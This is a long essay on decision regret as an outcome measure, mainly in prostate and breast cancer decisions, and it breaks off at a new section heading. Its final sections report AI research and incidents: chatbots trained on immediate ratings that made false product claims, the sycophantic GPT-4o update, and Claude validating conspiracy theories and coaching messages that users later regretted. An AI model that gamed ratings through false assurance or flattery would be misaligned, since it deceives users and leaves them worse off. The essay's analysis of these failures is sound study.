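Regret was unlikely to differ between the two groups in this trial, because about the same share of women in each went for screening, and three months is too soon for most of the benefits or harms of screening to appear. A woman harmed by overdiagnosis may never find out, since she will probably believe that screening saved her life.

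### A trial where the outcomes were often bad

Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues studied a decision with more potential for regret. Between 2008 and 2011, they randomised 240 men with localised prostate cancer at three Dutch hospitals, 77 to usual care and 163 to usual care plus a decision aid. The Dutch Cancer Society funded the trial. The men could have surgery, external radiotherapy or, if suitable, brachytherapy, in which doctors place radioactive sources inside the prostate. The trial excluded men who wanted active surveillance. A researcher went through the aid with each man in the decision-aid group in a separate consultation and gave him the figures to take home.

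The team wrote 18 statements, each rated from 1 (no regret) to 5, to measure regret about the process, the option and the outcome separately. They asked about the process two weeks after the decision and before treatment, so that the result of treatment could not influence the answers. At 6 and 12 months after treatment, they asked about the option and the outcome and gave the men the DRS.

| | With the aid | Usual care | P value |
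|---|---|---|---|
| Process regret, before treatment | 1.85 | 1.83 | 0.78 |
| Option regret, 12 months | 1.58 | 1.68 | 0.30 |
| Outcome regret, 12 months | 2.16 | 2.29 | 0.32 |
| DRS, 6 months | 14.2 | 15.7 | 0.52 |
| DRS, 12 months | 16.1 | 19.4 | 0.19 |

None of the differences is significant, but only 201 men answered at 12 months. By rough arithmetic, the 95% interval around the DRS difference of 3.3 points runs from about 8 points lower with the aid to about 2 points higher, so the aid could easily reduce regret by a worthwhile amount.

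The two groups also had the same regret about how they decided, which is harder to explain because the aid did change the process. Of the men who had it, 95% said they had been involved in the decision, compared with 83% of the others. One likely reason is that "usual care" in this study was better than normal. The urologists had been told not to settle on a treatment at the first consultation, so every man had time to think and a second appointment. A man also can't easily regret lacking information that he doesn't know exists. On average, the men agreed that they had made a well-informed choice and had weighed the pros and cons.

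Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues had planned to look separately at men with serious side effects, because two theories make opposite predictions about how a decision aid would affect them. Decision Justification Theory implies that the aid should soften their regret, while a theory that stresses patients' vulnerability implies more self-blame, since some men would rather not be responsible for the choice.

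Among men with serious side effects, the mean DRS score was 17.8 with the aid and 23.9 without it (P = 0.061). Among the other men, it was 11.4 with the aid and 12.8 without it. These results lean towards the justification theory and do not support the fear of self-blame. The evidence is weak, though, because chance could easily produce the difference between the two groups' benefits (6.1 and 1.4 points) in a trial this small.

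Among men with side effects, those with intermediate-risk or high-risk cancer had less option regret if they had used the aid, but those with low-risk cancer had more (1.77 with the aid, 1.53 without). Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues write that the aid lowered regret less in low-risk men, but their own figures show that regret was higher. A speculative explanation is that the aid left out surveillance, the option that low-risk men have most reason to wish they had heard about. The team presented the whole analysis as exploratory.

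### Why regret barely moves

The simplest explanation is the floor effect. In the mammography trial, more than 40% of the women had no regret to reduce. If so, aids should reduce regret more for decisions that people often regret. The larger difference among Dutch men with side effects fits that prediction but does not establish it. A proper test would be a large trial in a group with much more regret, such as the people with chronic pain whom Naye and colleagues surveyed.

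Researchers may also be measuring regret too early. In the Dutch trial, the gap in DRS scores grew from 1.5 points at six months to 3.3 at twelve, though the growth could be due to chance, and van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues thought a year might be too short. Surveying participants in finished trials again after five or ten years would settle the question for less money than starting new trials, provided that enough participants reply.

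Another possibility is that most patients would have chosen the same option without the aid. Even when an aid does change choices, its effect on average regret should be small. Suppose an aid moves 10 men in every 100 from surgery to surveillance, and suppose, generously, that the treatment caused the whole gap in regret between those groups in CEASAR (16% against 7%). The aid would then spare about one man in 100 from regret. *Treatment decision making in patients with prostatic disorders*, a Dutch thesis, reports that men who used its prostate cancer aid chose surveillance more often, but their regret after 12 months was no different.

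The same dilution applies to the decision process. The Dutch aid raised the share of men who felt involved by 12 percentage points. If feeling involved lowered a man's regret by 10 points, which would be a large effect, the group average would fall by only 1.2. The closeness to Cochrane's 1.23 is a coincidence, but the example shows that a pooled difference near zero is compatible with a real reduction in regret for a minority of patients.

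The explanation most damaging to regret as a measure would be that people regret how things turned out, regardless of how they chose. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, compare a treatment decision to a bet, which should be judged by its odds rather than its result. In the Dutch trial, about two-thirds of the men in each group had serious side effects, so regret scores that depended only on side effects would have been nearly equal between groups. Side effects were associated with larger differences in regret than the aid was. Men who had them scored 11 points higher than men who did not in usual care, and 6 points higher with the aid.

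Researchers would need a trial with thousands of participants to separate this explanation from the others, and they would have to ask about regret before and after the outcome was known. If only outcomes matter, patients with the same outcome should have the same regret whether or not they used the decision aid. If a justified choice protects people from regret, the aid should reduce regret mainly among patients whose treatment went badly. This comparison is valid only if the aid doesn't change the outcomes, because otherwise the patients with side effects in one group are not comparable to those in the other.

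*The comparative effectiveness of decision aids in diverse populations with early stage prostate cancer* (Pacyna, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned trial with some of these features. The trial would compare two decision aids, separately and together, with usual care, and measure regret and urinary, bowel and sexual function in the same men at 12 months. But it would randomize whole urology practices, only five per group, so the groups would be less likely to have similar patients than if each man were randomized individually.

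On present evidence, the low starting scores and the small changes in what patients do are enough to explain an average effect of about a point. The small effect doesn't imply that regret is unrelated to how people decide. But a researcher with 200 patients could not tell a good decision aid from a useless one using a regret questionnaire, and could easily do so using a knowledge test.

### Does the choice fit the person's values?

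Many researchers prefer to ask whether an informed patient got the option that suits what he cares about, which Sepucha and colleagues call decision quality. It has two parts, knowledge and values-choice congruence. Researchers test knowledge with factual questions instead of asking patients how informed they feel. To measure congruence, they find out what matters to the patient and calculate how well his choice matches it.

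The figures in the Dutch aid can show how this might work. Suppose a man rates how bad each harm would be for him, with losing his erections as 1. He gives 3 to signs of the cancer within five years, 3 to severe bowel problems and 4 to severe urinary problems. Multiplying each rating by the number of men affected gives a total for each treatment, and the lowest total is the best fit:

| Men affected per 100 | His rating | Surgery | Brachytherapy | External radiotherapy |
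|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of cancer within 5 years | 3 | 19 | 20 | 24 |
| Loss of erections | 1 | 70 | 35 | 40 |
| Severe urinary problems | 4 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Severe bowel problems | 3 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| **Weighted total** | | **169** | **146** | **147** |

His choice counts as congruent if he has brachytherapy but not if he has external radiotherapy, although their totals differ by only one. If he had rated urinary problems 5 instead of 4, the totals would be 178, 152 and 149, and external radiotherapy would count as congruent instead of brachytherapy. Few people know how they feel about incontinence that precisely before they have had it.

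Sepucha and colleagues found that only 13 of 86 trials had measured whether patients' choices matched their values, and that definitions of a match varied considerably. Munro, Stacey and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing treatment and screening options congruent with values*, concluded that decision aids had a small positive effect, though sample sizes and differences between studies limited this finding. The later Cochrane estimate looks much bigger, with a risk ratio of 1.75. At that ratio, if 30% of patients made an informed choice that fitted their values under usual care, about 52% would do so with an aid. Cochrane has only moderate confidence in the figure because few trials reported this outcome.

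The German trial shows how much the results can depend on the scoring. Reder and Kolip counted a woman's choice as informed if she answered at least four of seven knowledge questions correctly and her attitude matched what she did. Attitude scores ran from −8 to +8, and zero counted as positive. If a woman passed the knowledge test but wasn't screened, her choice therefore counted as informed with an attitude score of −1 but uninformed with a score of 0. A woman who wanted to be screened but whose appointment fell after the three months also counted as a mismatch.

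Nearly all the improvement in that trial came from knowledge. Just after the aid, about 92% of the women with adequate knowledge in each group counted as making an informed choice. The women who used the aid knew more, but their intentions do not seem to have matched their attitudes any better. Since an aid teaches much of what the knowledge questions test, part of its success on a combined measure is nearly guaranteed.

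Patients can also change their stated values to fit a choice they have already made, so the two would match even if the decision was no better. Asking about values before the choice avoids this but misses what patients learn about themselves while deciding.

Kaltoft, Cunich and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing decision quality in patient-centred care requires a preference-sensitive measure*, propose letting patients set the standard. Their web tool, MyDecisionQuality, has eight criteria for a good decision. The patient says how important each one is and how well the decision just taken met it, and the tool combines the two into a score:

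quality = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + w₈ × r₈

where w is the importance of a criterion, as a share of the total, and r is its rating out of 100. The tool also calculates what a perfect rating on each criterion would have added. If a criterion carries a quarter of the weight and the patient rates it 40, that is 0.25 × 60, or 15 points, so she knows what to work on next time. One measure can then serve for any illness. But it relies on patients' ratings of their own decisions, and a patient who was never told about an option may rate a poor decision highly.

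Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) recommend in *Clarifying Values* that future evaluations of methods for helping patients work out their values report both regret and congruence, meaning how well a patient's choice fits their values. Linking the two measures for each patient would show whether patients with more congruent choices later regret them less, which group averages cannot show.

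## Should low regret be the goal?

Low regret is good for patients, but it is a poor target for the people who advise them. If a hospital judges its doctors by regret scores, the doctors can lower those scores by helping patients choose well or by keeping them from thinking hard about the choice.

### The burden of thinking it through

*Decisional conflict, regret and the burden of rational decision-making* (Vickers, 2017) begins with a moral dilemma from a school lesson. The pupils had to imagine meeting soldiers in the jungle who were about to execute some villagers, and an officer who offered a deal that required the pupils to do some killing. Someone with a fixed rule against killing can answer immediately, but someone who weighs the lives on each side will be torn beforehand and perhaps haunted afterwards, whatever they decide.

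In medicine, too, many treatment choices involve a real loss whichever option the patient takes. A patient who thinks carefully notices those losses, so he feels torn before he chooses (decisional conflict). He is also more prone to regret afterwards, because he knows exactly what he gave up. A patient who does as he is told may feel neither conflict nor regret. A trial that counts low conflict and low regret as success may therefore favour whichever method made patients think less.

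Two of Vickers's examples show this. In one, a man with low-risk prostate cancer gets good advice and his conflict rises, perhaps because he arrived certain that the cancer had to come out and then learned that he could reasonably leave it alone. In the other, a surgeon's bad advice to "man up" lowers the patient's conflict and regret.

Researchers do use decisional conflict in the way Vickers criticises. *Realizing better doctor-patient dialogue about choices in palliative care* describes an online tool for people with cancer who are considering an early trial of a new drug, palliative care or both. Its developers judge its success mainly by decisional conflict and regard a fall as a sign of better decision-making. Yet someone facing that choice has good reason to feel torn. *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research*, a review of how people decide on behalf of others,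 notes that the older theory that conflict is always harmful has been challenged by a newer view that it can make people deliberate properly.

One defence of the conflict scale is that it predicts regret. In the family practices that Becerra-Perez and colleagues studied, patients who had decisional conflict in the consultation were more likely to regret the decision two weeks later. But this association doesn't show that either feeling is a sign of a bad decision, because a hard choice would produce both even in a patient who handled it well.

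A better defence comes from the Cochrane review of decision aids, in which patients with an aid knew more, felt less uninformed and had no more regret than those without one. If careful thought usually made people miserable, the patients with aids should have had more regret, so Vickers's mechanism is probably not typical of decision aids. The review does not show that the scores are safe as targets, though, because the trials tested aids designed to inform patients, not the behaviour of an adviser judged only on low scores.

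### Would it help to wait?

Misra-Hebert and Kattan (2017) replied in *Comment on*, a letter to the same journal, that high conflict is acceptable soon after a patient hears the options. Conflict would then mislead researchers only if they measured it too early. In *Response re*, Vickers (2017) identifies their main point as the claim that conflict is a problematic endpoint, but only in the short term.

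Some evidence supports their view of timing. *Decisional conflict of physicians during the decision-making process* measured German doctors' conflict five times as they decided how to treat a simulated patient with advanced cancer. Their average conflict score rose from 45.7 to 53.6 when they read her chart, then fell at each later step, ending at 37.9. A researcher who stopped measuring after the chart would have concluded that information made the doctors worse at deciding.

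Patients' decisional conflict can also stay low once it has fallen. *Decision coaching for healthy women with BRCA1/2 pathogenic variants* reports a randomised trial of 389 women who carried gene variants that raise the risk of cancer. Conflict had fallen in both groups by week 12 and stayed nearly stable until six months, but it was lower among the women who received coaching. The trial did not measure conflict between the start and week 12, so it would have missed any early rise.

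Waiting therefore solves the case of the man whose conflict rises after good advice, provided he settles down later. It doesn't help with the surgeon, whose patient feels sure on the day and may still feel sure a year later if the operation goes well. Some choices also remain close however long a patient thinks about them, and a patient who stays uncertain about those is seeing the options accurately.

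The reply is an even weaker defence of regret scores, because researchers already measure regret after the decision. Vickers is more convincing on whether low scores should be the target, but Misra-Hebert and Kattan make a good point about how to run a trial. Researchers could apply both points by measuring conflict late and checking separately what patients know.

### Planning for the futures a patient may regret

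The case for basing medical decisions on regret is stronger when doctors consider possible regret before the choice than when they score it afterwards. In *First ensure no regret*, a two-page article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Ghinea (2025) starts from the principle that information is valuable only if it could change a decision. Since getting information takes time and sometimes money, doctor and patient must choose what to find out. Ghinea argues that the most valuable information concerns the possible futures a patient may regret, and proposes building informed consent around minimising that regret.

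Suppose a man would choose surveillance whether his risk of metastases was 7% or 10%. Spending half the appointment getting that figure right would not help him. He could change his mind after being asked how he would feel if the cancer spread and an operation might have prevented it, or if he needed a pad after surgery for a cancer that would never have harmed him.

An earlier article, *The role of regret in informed consent* (2009), gives a reason to think this suits the way people decide. It cites evidence that people consenting to treatment act intuitively and pay more attention to how large an outcome is than how likely it is. That tendency is also a danger, because a vivid but rare disaster could dominate the conversation.

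In decision theory, the regret of an option is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome that was available in the same circumstances. Suppose the man rates the two futures he fears at 100 and 40. The ProtecT figures imply that surgery would prevent metastases in roughly 5 men out of 100:

| | Surgery would prevent metastases (5%) | Surgery would not (95%) | Worst regret | Average regret |
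|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Surgery | 0 | 40 | 40 | 38 |

Surgery avoids the worst regret, but surveillance gives him the lowest regret on average as long as the chance that surgery would help is below about 29%. Within that range the two rules recommend opposite treatments, so advice to "minimise regret" has to specify which rule it means.

The second rule is also familiar. The best available outcome in each column is the same whichever option he takes, so the option with the lowest average regret always has the best average outcome. Regret adds something new only if it changes what doctor and patient talk about, or if the feeling itself counts as a harm. Both seem reasonable, and neither requires a hospital to score doctors on how patients feel later.

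### Is likely regret a reason to refuse treatment?

Doctors sometimes refuse to provide a treatment because the patient may regret it, even when she is competent, informed and asking for it. In *The Role of Regret in Medical Decision-making* (2017), the philosopher Paddy McQueen argues that possible regret is not often a good reason to withhold a treatment, and that a patient who later regrets a treatment did not necessarily make a mistake in how she decided.

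The argument is strongest for what McQueen calls personally transformative treatments, which alter a person's identity. Neither the patient nor her doctor can know beforehand whether she will regret such a treatment, because it will change the person who judges it. The decision should depend on whether she has good enough reasons now. McQueen thinks that in these cases doctors should not even bring up regret.

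Voluntary sterilisation is one of the treatments the paper discusses. In the American CREST study, about 20% of women sterilised at 30 or younger expressed regret within 14 years. A surgeon who turned away 100 such women would spare about 20 of them that regret, but would also deny the operation to about 80 who would not have expressed any. Some of the women turned away might regret having children they did not want, but a survey of sterilised patients would not record that regret.

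McQueen's case for keeping silent about regret is less convincing. A 24-year-old cannot know how she will feel at 38, but she can know how often women like her have changed their minds, and she may want to consider that. McQueen could answer that other women's later feelings have no bearing on the patient's present reasons. Still, a doctor who mentions the figure and then respects her choice has not withheld anything. Ghinea's approach allows this, as long as the conversation about regret informs the patient and does not become a test she has to pass.

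*When should we regret?* (McQueen, 2017) gives the more general theory behind this view. It argues that a person should reject regret about a decision if the reasons she had at the time, given who she was then, justified it. For example, Kim, a 48-year-old banker, now wishes she had worked for the environment. She enjoyed finance when she was young, so she has nothing to reproach herself for, though she has good reason to change jobs. Joe, however, studied physics to please his parents when he already knew he wanted to study music, so he should accept his regret and learn from it.

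McQueen acknowledges that people who reject their regret as unjustified may still feel it. Her theory is about whether people should blame themselves, and it does not show that unjustified regret is harmless. It also covers only the person who decides, not the adviser. If a doctor never mentions radiotherapy, a patient who chooses surgery may have made a justified choice given what she knew. She would still have good reason to complain about the doctor, even though she has no reason to blame herself.

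### A good decision regretted, and a bad one not

*When a Patient Regrets Having Undergone a Carefully and Jointly Considered Treatment* (Selby, Aquina and Pawlik, 2020) discusses a fictional case. Ms S is 60 and has early breast cancer. Over several visits, she and her surgeon compare removing the breast with removing only the tumour, followed by radiotherapy, usually five days a week for five or six weeks. She wants to avoid radiotherapy, so they agree on mastectomy. The operation goes well and there is no sign that the cancer has spread, but she now wishes she had kept her breast.

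Selby and colleagues conclude that regret like hers can follow from a sound decision and need not mean that shared decision-making failed. They suggest that the surgeon should instead look back at the conversation and ask whether it covered the risks, benefits, alternatives and prospect of regret, and whether the patient made up her own mind.

Ms S may not have known, when she chose her operation, that survival is the same with either one. She says she has been reading this, as if it were news to her. Her surgeon, Dr J, agrees, and reminds her that they discussed radiotherapy and all the relevant details, but does not specifically say that they discussed survival. If Dr J left it out, Ms S chose without a fact that might have changed her mind. Selby and colleagues suggest that she may partly regret the process. Her score alone could not show whether she had been told about survival, because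 she might give the same answers either way.

In the reverse case, a man with low-risk prostate cancer sees a surgeon for ten minutes. The surgeon tells him to be brave and have the operation, and doesn't mention surveillance or the chance of losing his erections. The man agrees. He is lucky, and a year later he is continent, his erections have recovered and his blood tests show no sign of cancer. He believes the surgeon saved his life, although he would very probably have survived without the operation.

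Their answers to the Decision Regret Scale might look like this:

| Statement | Ms S | Points | The lucky man | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Disagree | 75 | Strongly agree | 0 |
| I regret the choice | Agree | 75 | Strongly disagree | 0 |
| I would choose the same again | Disagree | 75 | Strongly agree | 0 |
| It did me a lot of harm | Neither | 50 | Strongly disagree | 0 |
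| It was a wise decision | Neither | 50 | Strongly agree | 0 |
| **Score** | | **65** | | **0** |

A hospital that ranked its surgeons by these scores would place the second above the first. Averaging over many patients would reduce the effect of luck, but perhaps not enough. In CEASAR, 84% of the men who had surgery did not have significant regret at five years. A surgeon who pushed every patient into an operation would probably do worse than that, since some would learn about surveillance and resent him, but a large majority could still be content.

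### Does taking part raise regret?

Selby and colleagues write that men with prostate cancer who were less involved in the decision had less regret. If so, shared decision-making could be the right way to treat patients and still raise their regret, because it reminds them that the choice was theirs. In CEASAR, however, men who had participated more had less regret.

Other evidence mostly agrees with CEASAR. According to ecancer's *Most men do not regret their choices for prostate cancer surgery*, men who took a more active part in the decision were about twice as likely to have a regret score below 15. SMSNA's *Some Men Regret Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* describes a survey at least 15 years after treatment, in which men who felt informed about their options were less likely to regret their decision. Nguyen and Wallis (2025), in *The impact of informed decision-making on prostate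 cancer survivorship*, comment on a Canadian survey that also linked regret to how informed and shared the decision was, though the survey did not use a validated measure of regret.

Selby and colleagues cite two studies for their claim but give no figures from either. One, by Lauren Hurwitz and colleagues, followed 652 men who had attended a clinic where several kinds of specialist see each patient. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that regret was consistently low after every treatment. Even the least involved men at such a clinic may have heard about all the options, so less involvement might mean that they trusted good advice, while at other clinics it might mean that nobody asked for their views.

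On balance, the evidence suggests that patients who participate more in decisions tend to regret them less, at least for prostate cancer. This evidence is correlational, and men in the 15-year survey reported their regret at the same time as they recalled how informed they had been, so unhappiness with the treatment may have affected their memories of the consultation. CEASAR is better evidence because it avoided that problem.

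### Lowering the score without improving the decision

A doctor who wanted lower regret scores could try lowering patients' expectations. AUANews' *Making the right choice* suggests that better counselling before treatment may reduce regret more than further improvements in treatment would. This is good advice if counselling makes expectations accurate. But in CEASAR, regret was associated with results that were worse than expected, and a doctor can also avoid those by being too pessimistic. If half of patients lose their erections and he tells them that nearly all do, the half who don't will be pleasantly surprised. Strong correlational evidence links expectations to regret, but it is an inference that deliberate pessimism would lower regret. Such pessimism could also do real harm by frightening men away from the treatment that suits them best.

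A doctor could also try to reduce regret by making the decision for the patient. The best evidence that this might help comes from decisions about someone else's life. *Facilitating patient centred decisions about serious illness care* reports that parents who felt responsible for withdrawing life support from a dying child seemed to suffer much more than parents whose doctors had made the choice. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, a study of relatives who decided for patients in intensive care, likewise notes that making the decision may cause part of their lasting distress. For some families, it is kind for a doctor to take on that burden. But the prostate cancer evidence points the other way, so this approach is unlikely to reduce regret for every decision.

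Leaving the alternatives unmentioned is the least supported of these methods. Men who had discussed all their options had less regret than the others, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.59 according to AUANews. Patients can also read about the alternatives later, as Ms S did. The method might still work on patients who never find out, because a patient cannot wish for a treatment he has never heard of. A regret questionnaire would be least able to identify those patients as badly advised.

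A clinic could lower its regret scores without any conversation with patients. It could send its questionnaires early, since ecancer reports lower regret with shorter follow-up. It could also refuse treatment to anyone who seems likely to regret it, which McQueen opposes, and then count only the patients it treated. Both are possible because of how researchers collect regret scores, but none of these sources shows a clinic doing either on purpose.

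Any adviser scored on regret, including an AI system, could end up using the same methods without anyone intending it. If developers reward answers that people later regret less, training will make such answers more common, whether they help people choose or just keep their hopes low. A shopping assistant could score well by warning every customer that the television will disappoint, or by recommending one model and never mentioning a better one. Training on immediate ratings can raise satisfaction while leaving people worse off, partly because it rewards overselling. Training on regret would reduce the reward for overselling but could reward underselling.

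## How has AI research used judgments made after the outcome?

Liang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to train AI systems on hindsight judgments, using a simulated shop in which a language model played the customers and simulated what happened to them. Other researchers have looked for regret among real users, or measured their well-being weeks after they received advice, but did not use the results for training.

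### A shop with a right answer

In each round, the shop offers three items from one of ten categories, such as televisions or laptops. Every item has a price and eight other features. The chatbot has a table of these, with some entries marked "not specified", while the customer has to ask the chatbot about them. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and after the conversation buys one item or nothing.

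Liang and colleagues score the result with a rule they call true utility:

- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
- A customer who buys an unsuitable item scores −1.
- A customer who buys a suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

If two of the televisions have 8K and cost $800 and $1,000, a customer who buys the more expensive one scores 0.8. The rule scores a bad purchase lower than a missed good one. A chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would average 0, which is higher than the average for a chatbot whose customers mostly buy the wrong television.

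### Foresight value and hindsight value

The foresight value of a conversation is how well the customer expects things to turn out, given what she believes when it ends. Its hindsight value is how well things turn out on average when the facts come from a source that the conversation cannot influence. In simplified notation:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z)

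Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K", and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility she can expect if s is true and she acts on what she now believes. The formulas differ only in the probabilities. What the chatbot tells the customer can change b(s | z), her own estimate of how likely s is, but not P(s), which comes from a separate "world model" that has no access to the conversation.

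Suppose the table does not list a television's resolution, and one in five such televisions has 8K. Buying it scores 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it does not.

| Chatbot's answer | Her belief that it has 8K | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It has 8K" | 90% | Buys it | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| "It probably doesn't have 8K" | 20% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Basing ratings on average outcomes instead of her expectations shifts the preference from the false assurance to the honest answer. But one time in five the television does have 8K, and a customer who judged by that outcome alone would reward the chatbot for a lucky guess. Such luck averages out only over many cases, as with surgeons and regret scores.

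Liang and colleagues argue mathematically that hindsight generally reduces misalignment, even if the simulated outcomes come from the AI system's own world model. That model may be wrong about televisions, but its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so exaggerating doesn't help the chatbot. The mistakes could still do other damage. If the world model overrated one brand, for example, training would presumably teach the chatbot to recommend that brand.

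### Satisfaction rose while utility fell

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as advisers. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and picked the better of two conversations. For each of three tasks (shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses), the team used 10,000 of these comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and another 1,200 examples for testing. They tried both PPO, a training method that uses a reward model, and DPO, which does not.

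When the judge rated conversations immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose steadily during training while true utility fell, ending below zero in the shop task. One trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K when none of the three did. The team then gave the judge "partial hindsight", or limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchased item met the requirement. Satisfaction and utility then rose together, and utility ended above zero. Immediate ratings also reduced utility in the restaurant and course tasks, and hindsight improved it.

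Training on the shop alone also changed how a model answered unrelated questions. On a benchmark for hallucination, or made-up facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight. Sycophancy, or flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, differed little (0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 in the same order, where lower is better).

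### Two hundred people try the chatbots

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with a version of Llama-3-8B trained on either immediate ratings or hindsight. There were ten shopping scenarios, with ten people using each version in each scenario. Participants received a requirement, asked about the feature or the price, saw the chatbot's pre-generated answers, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose to keep the item or return it. The study's regret rate is the share who returned it.

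| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Among people who used the first chatbot, immediate satisfaction did not correlate significantly with true utility.

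A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that about half of the people who used the first chatbot bought an unsuitable item, compared with at most about 15% of those who used the second. Both figures are below the regret rates, even when only buyers are counted. So some people probably returned items that met the requirement, perhaps because they had overpaid.

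The second chatbot's average utility of 0.43 means that at least 43% of the people who used it bought something suitable, so it did not succeed simply by putting people off. But people who bought nothing received no further information, so those whom a chatbot had talked out of a suitable television never learned that it would have suited them. Their second ratings could not reflect this underselling, for the same reason that a regret questionnaire cannot detect the harm to a patient who never hears about surveillance.

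### Why the shop is an easy test

The judge with partial hindsight learned whether the item met the requirement. The true utility score depends mostly on that fact, so hindsight in the shop comes close to giving the judge the right answer. A patient's hindsight is weaker because he never sees how the rejected treatment would have gone. Liang and colleagues could calculate true utility only because they wrote the rule for it and knew every item's features, and doctors have nothing equivalent for a patient.

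The shop also avoids timing problems, because participants learned the outcome in the same session and had no time to forget what the chatbot had told them or get used to a poor television. The researchers gave them a requirement to shop for, and a person who doesn't care about 8K may return a television more readily than someone who chose it for their living room.

Real people tested the trained chatbots, but a language model made the comparisons used to train them. Both chatbots were also far smaller and older than the systems people now ask for advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages may need more elaborate simulations. The experiment is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward false assurances when users cannot check them, but much weaker evidence that hindsight judgments would work as well for choosing a career or treatment.

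### When OpenAI trained on thumbs-up ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made it worse in some cases. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings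 contributed, because OpenAI did not report the effect of each change.

Immediate judgments also influenced the decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, though none of its checks before release specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

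In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback". Liang and colleagues produced the same failure in their shop, but this one occurred in a product with a huge number of users. OpenAI reports no ratings from people who had acted on the model's answers, so the case does not show that hindsight judgments would have prevented the failure.

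OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within two days of completing the release, partly through user feedback, so immediate reactions had some value. The company says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, was more worried about positive ratings and thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. These views are compatible, because a person may recognise a bad answer at once but need to act on a pleasing one before discovering what was wrong with it.

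### Signs of regret in Claude conversations

People sometimes return to a conversation with a chatbot and report what happened when they followed its advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for such reports in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, another version of Claude read and classified the conversations.

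The team studied "disempowerment", which it defines as having false beliefs, making value judgments that are not truly one's own, or acting against one's values. Most of the classifications concern only the potential for disempowerment, such as when Claude writes every message in a person's romantic relationship. The team called disempowerment "actualised" when the conversation contained signs that it had happened, including expressions of regret.

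They found actualised distortion of people's actions in 0.018% of conversations (about 270) and of their beliefs in 0.048% (about 720). In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately and felt that the messages did not sound like them. Some of the messages led to rejection or made a conflict worse.

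These rates are probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They did not question users and could not follow them from one conversation to the next. For example, if a man sent a message, lost his girlfriend and never returned to that conversation, the data would not show any regret he felt.

Measuring regret also missed people who never realised anything was wrong. In another group of about 50 cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and the consequences included financial losses and legal trouble. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. If developers had used regret as the training label, those conversations would have counted as successes.

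Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment | Higher |
| Signs that the person had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the person had acted against their values | Much lower |
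| Signs that the person had made value judgments that were not their own | Much lower |

This is the closest match in data from real use to the reversal in the shop, where satisfaction fell once people knew the outcome. But the table compares different conversations, so it doesn't show the same conversation going from liked to disliked. Ratings in the last two rows are also low partly because the signs used to place conversations there often included regret. Some of the ratings may be hindsight judgments, since a person who comes back to complain can click thumbs-down then.

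People who rate conversations are also self-selected, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The data do not show how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. The higher ratings for risky conversations might mean that people like being told what to do, or that those who ask for such help are generally more enthusiastic about Claude.

A separate experiment suggests that training does not simply copy users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering, so the model neither favoured such answers, as users apparently do, nor selected against them.

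### Two to three weeks after the advice

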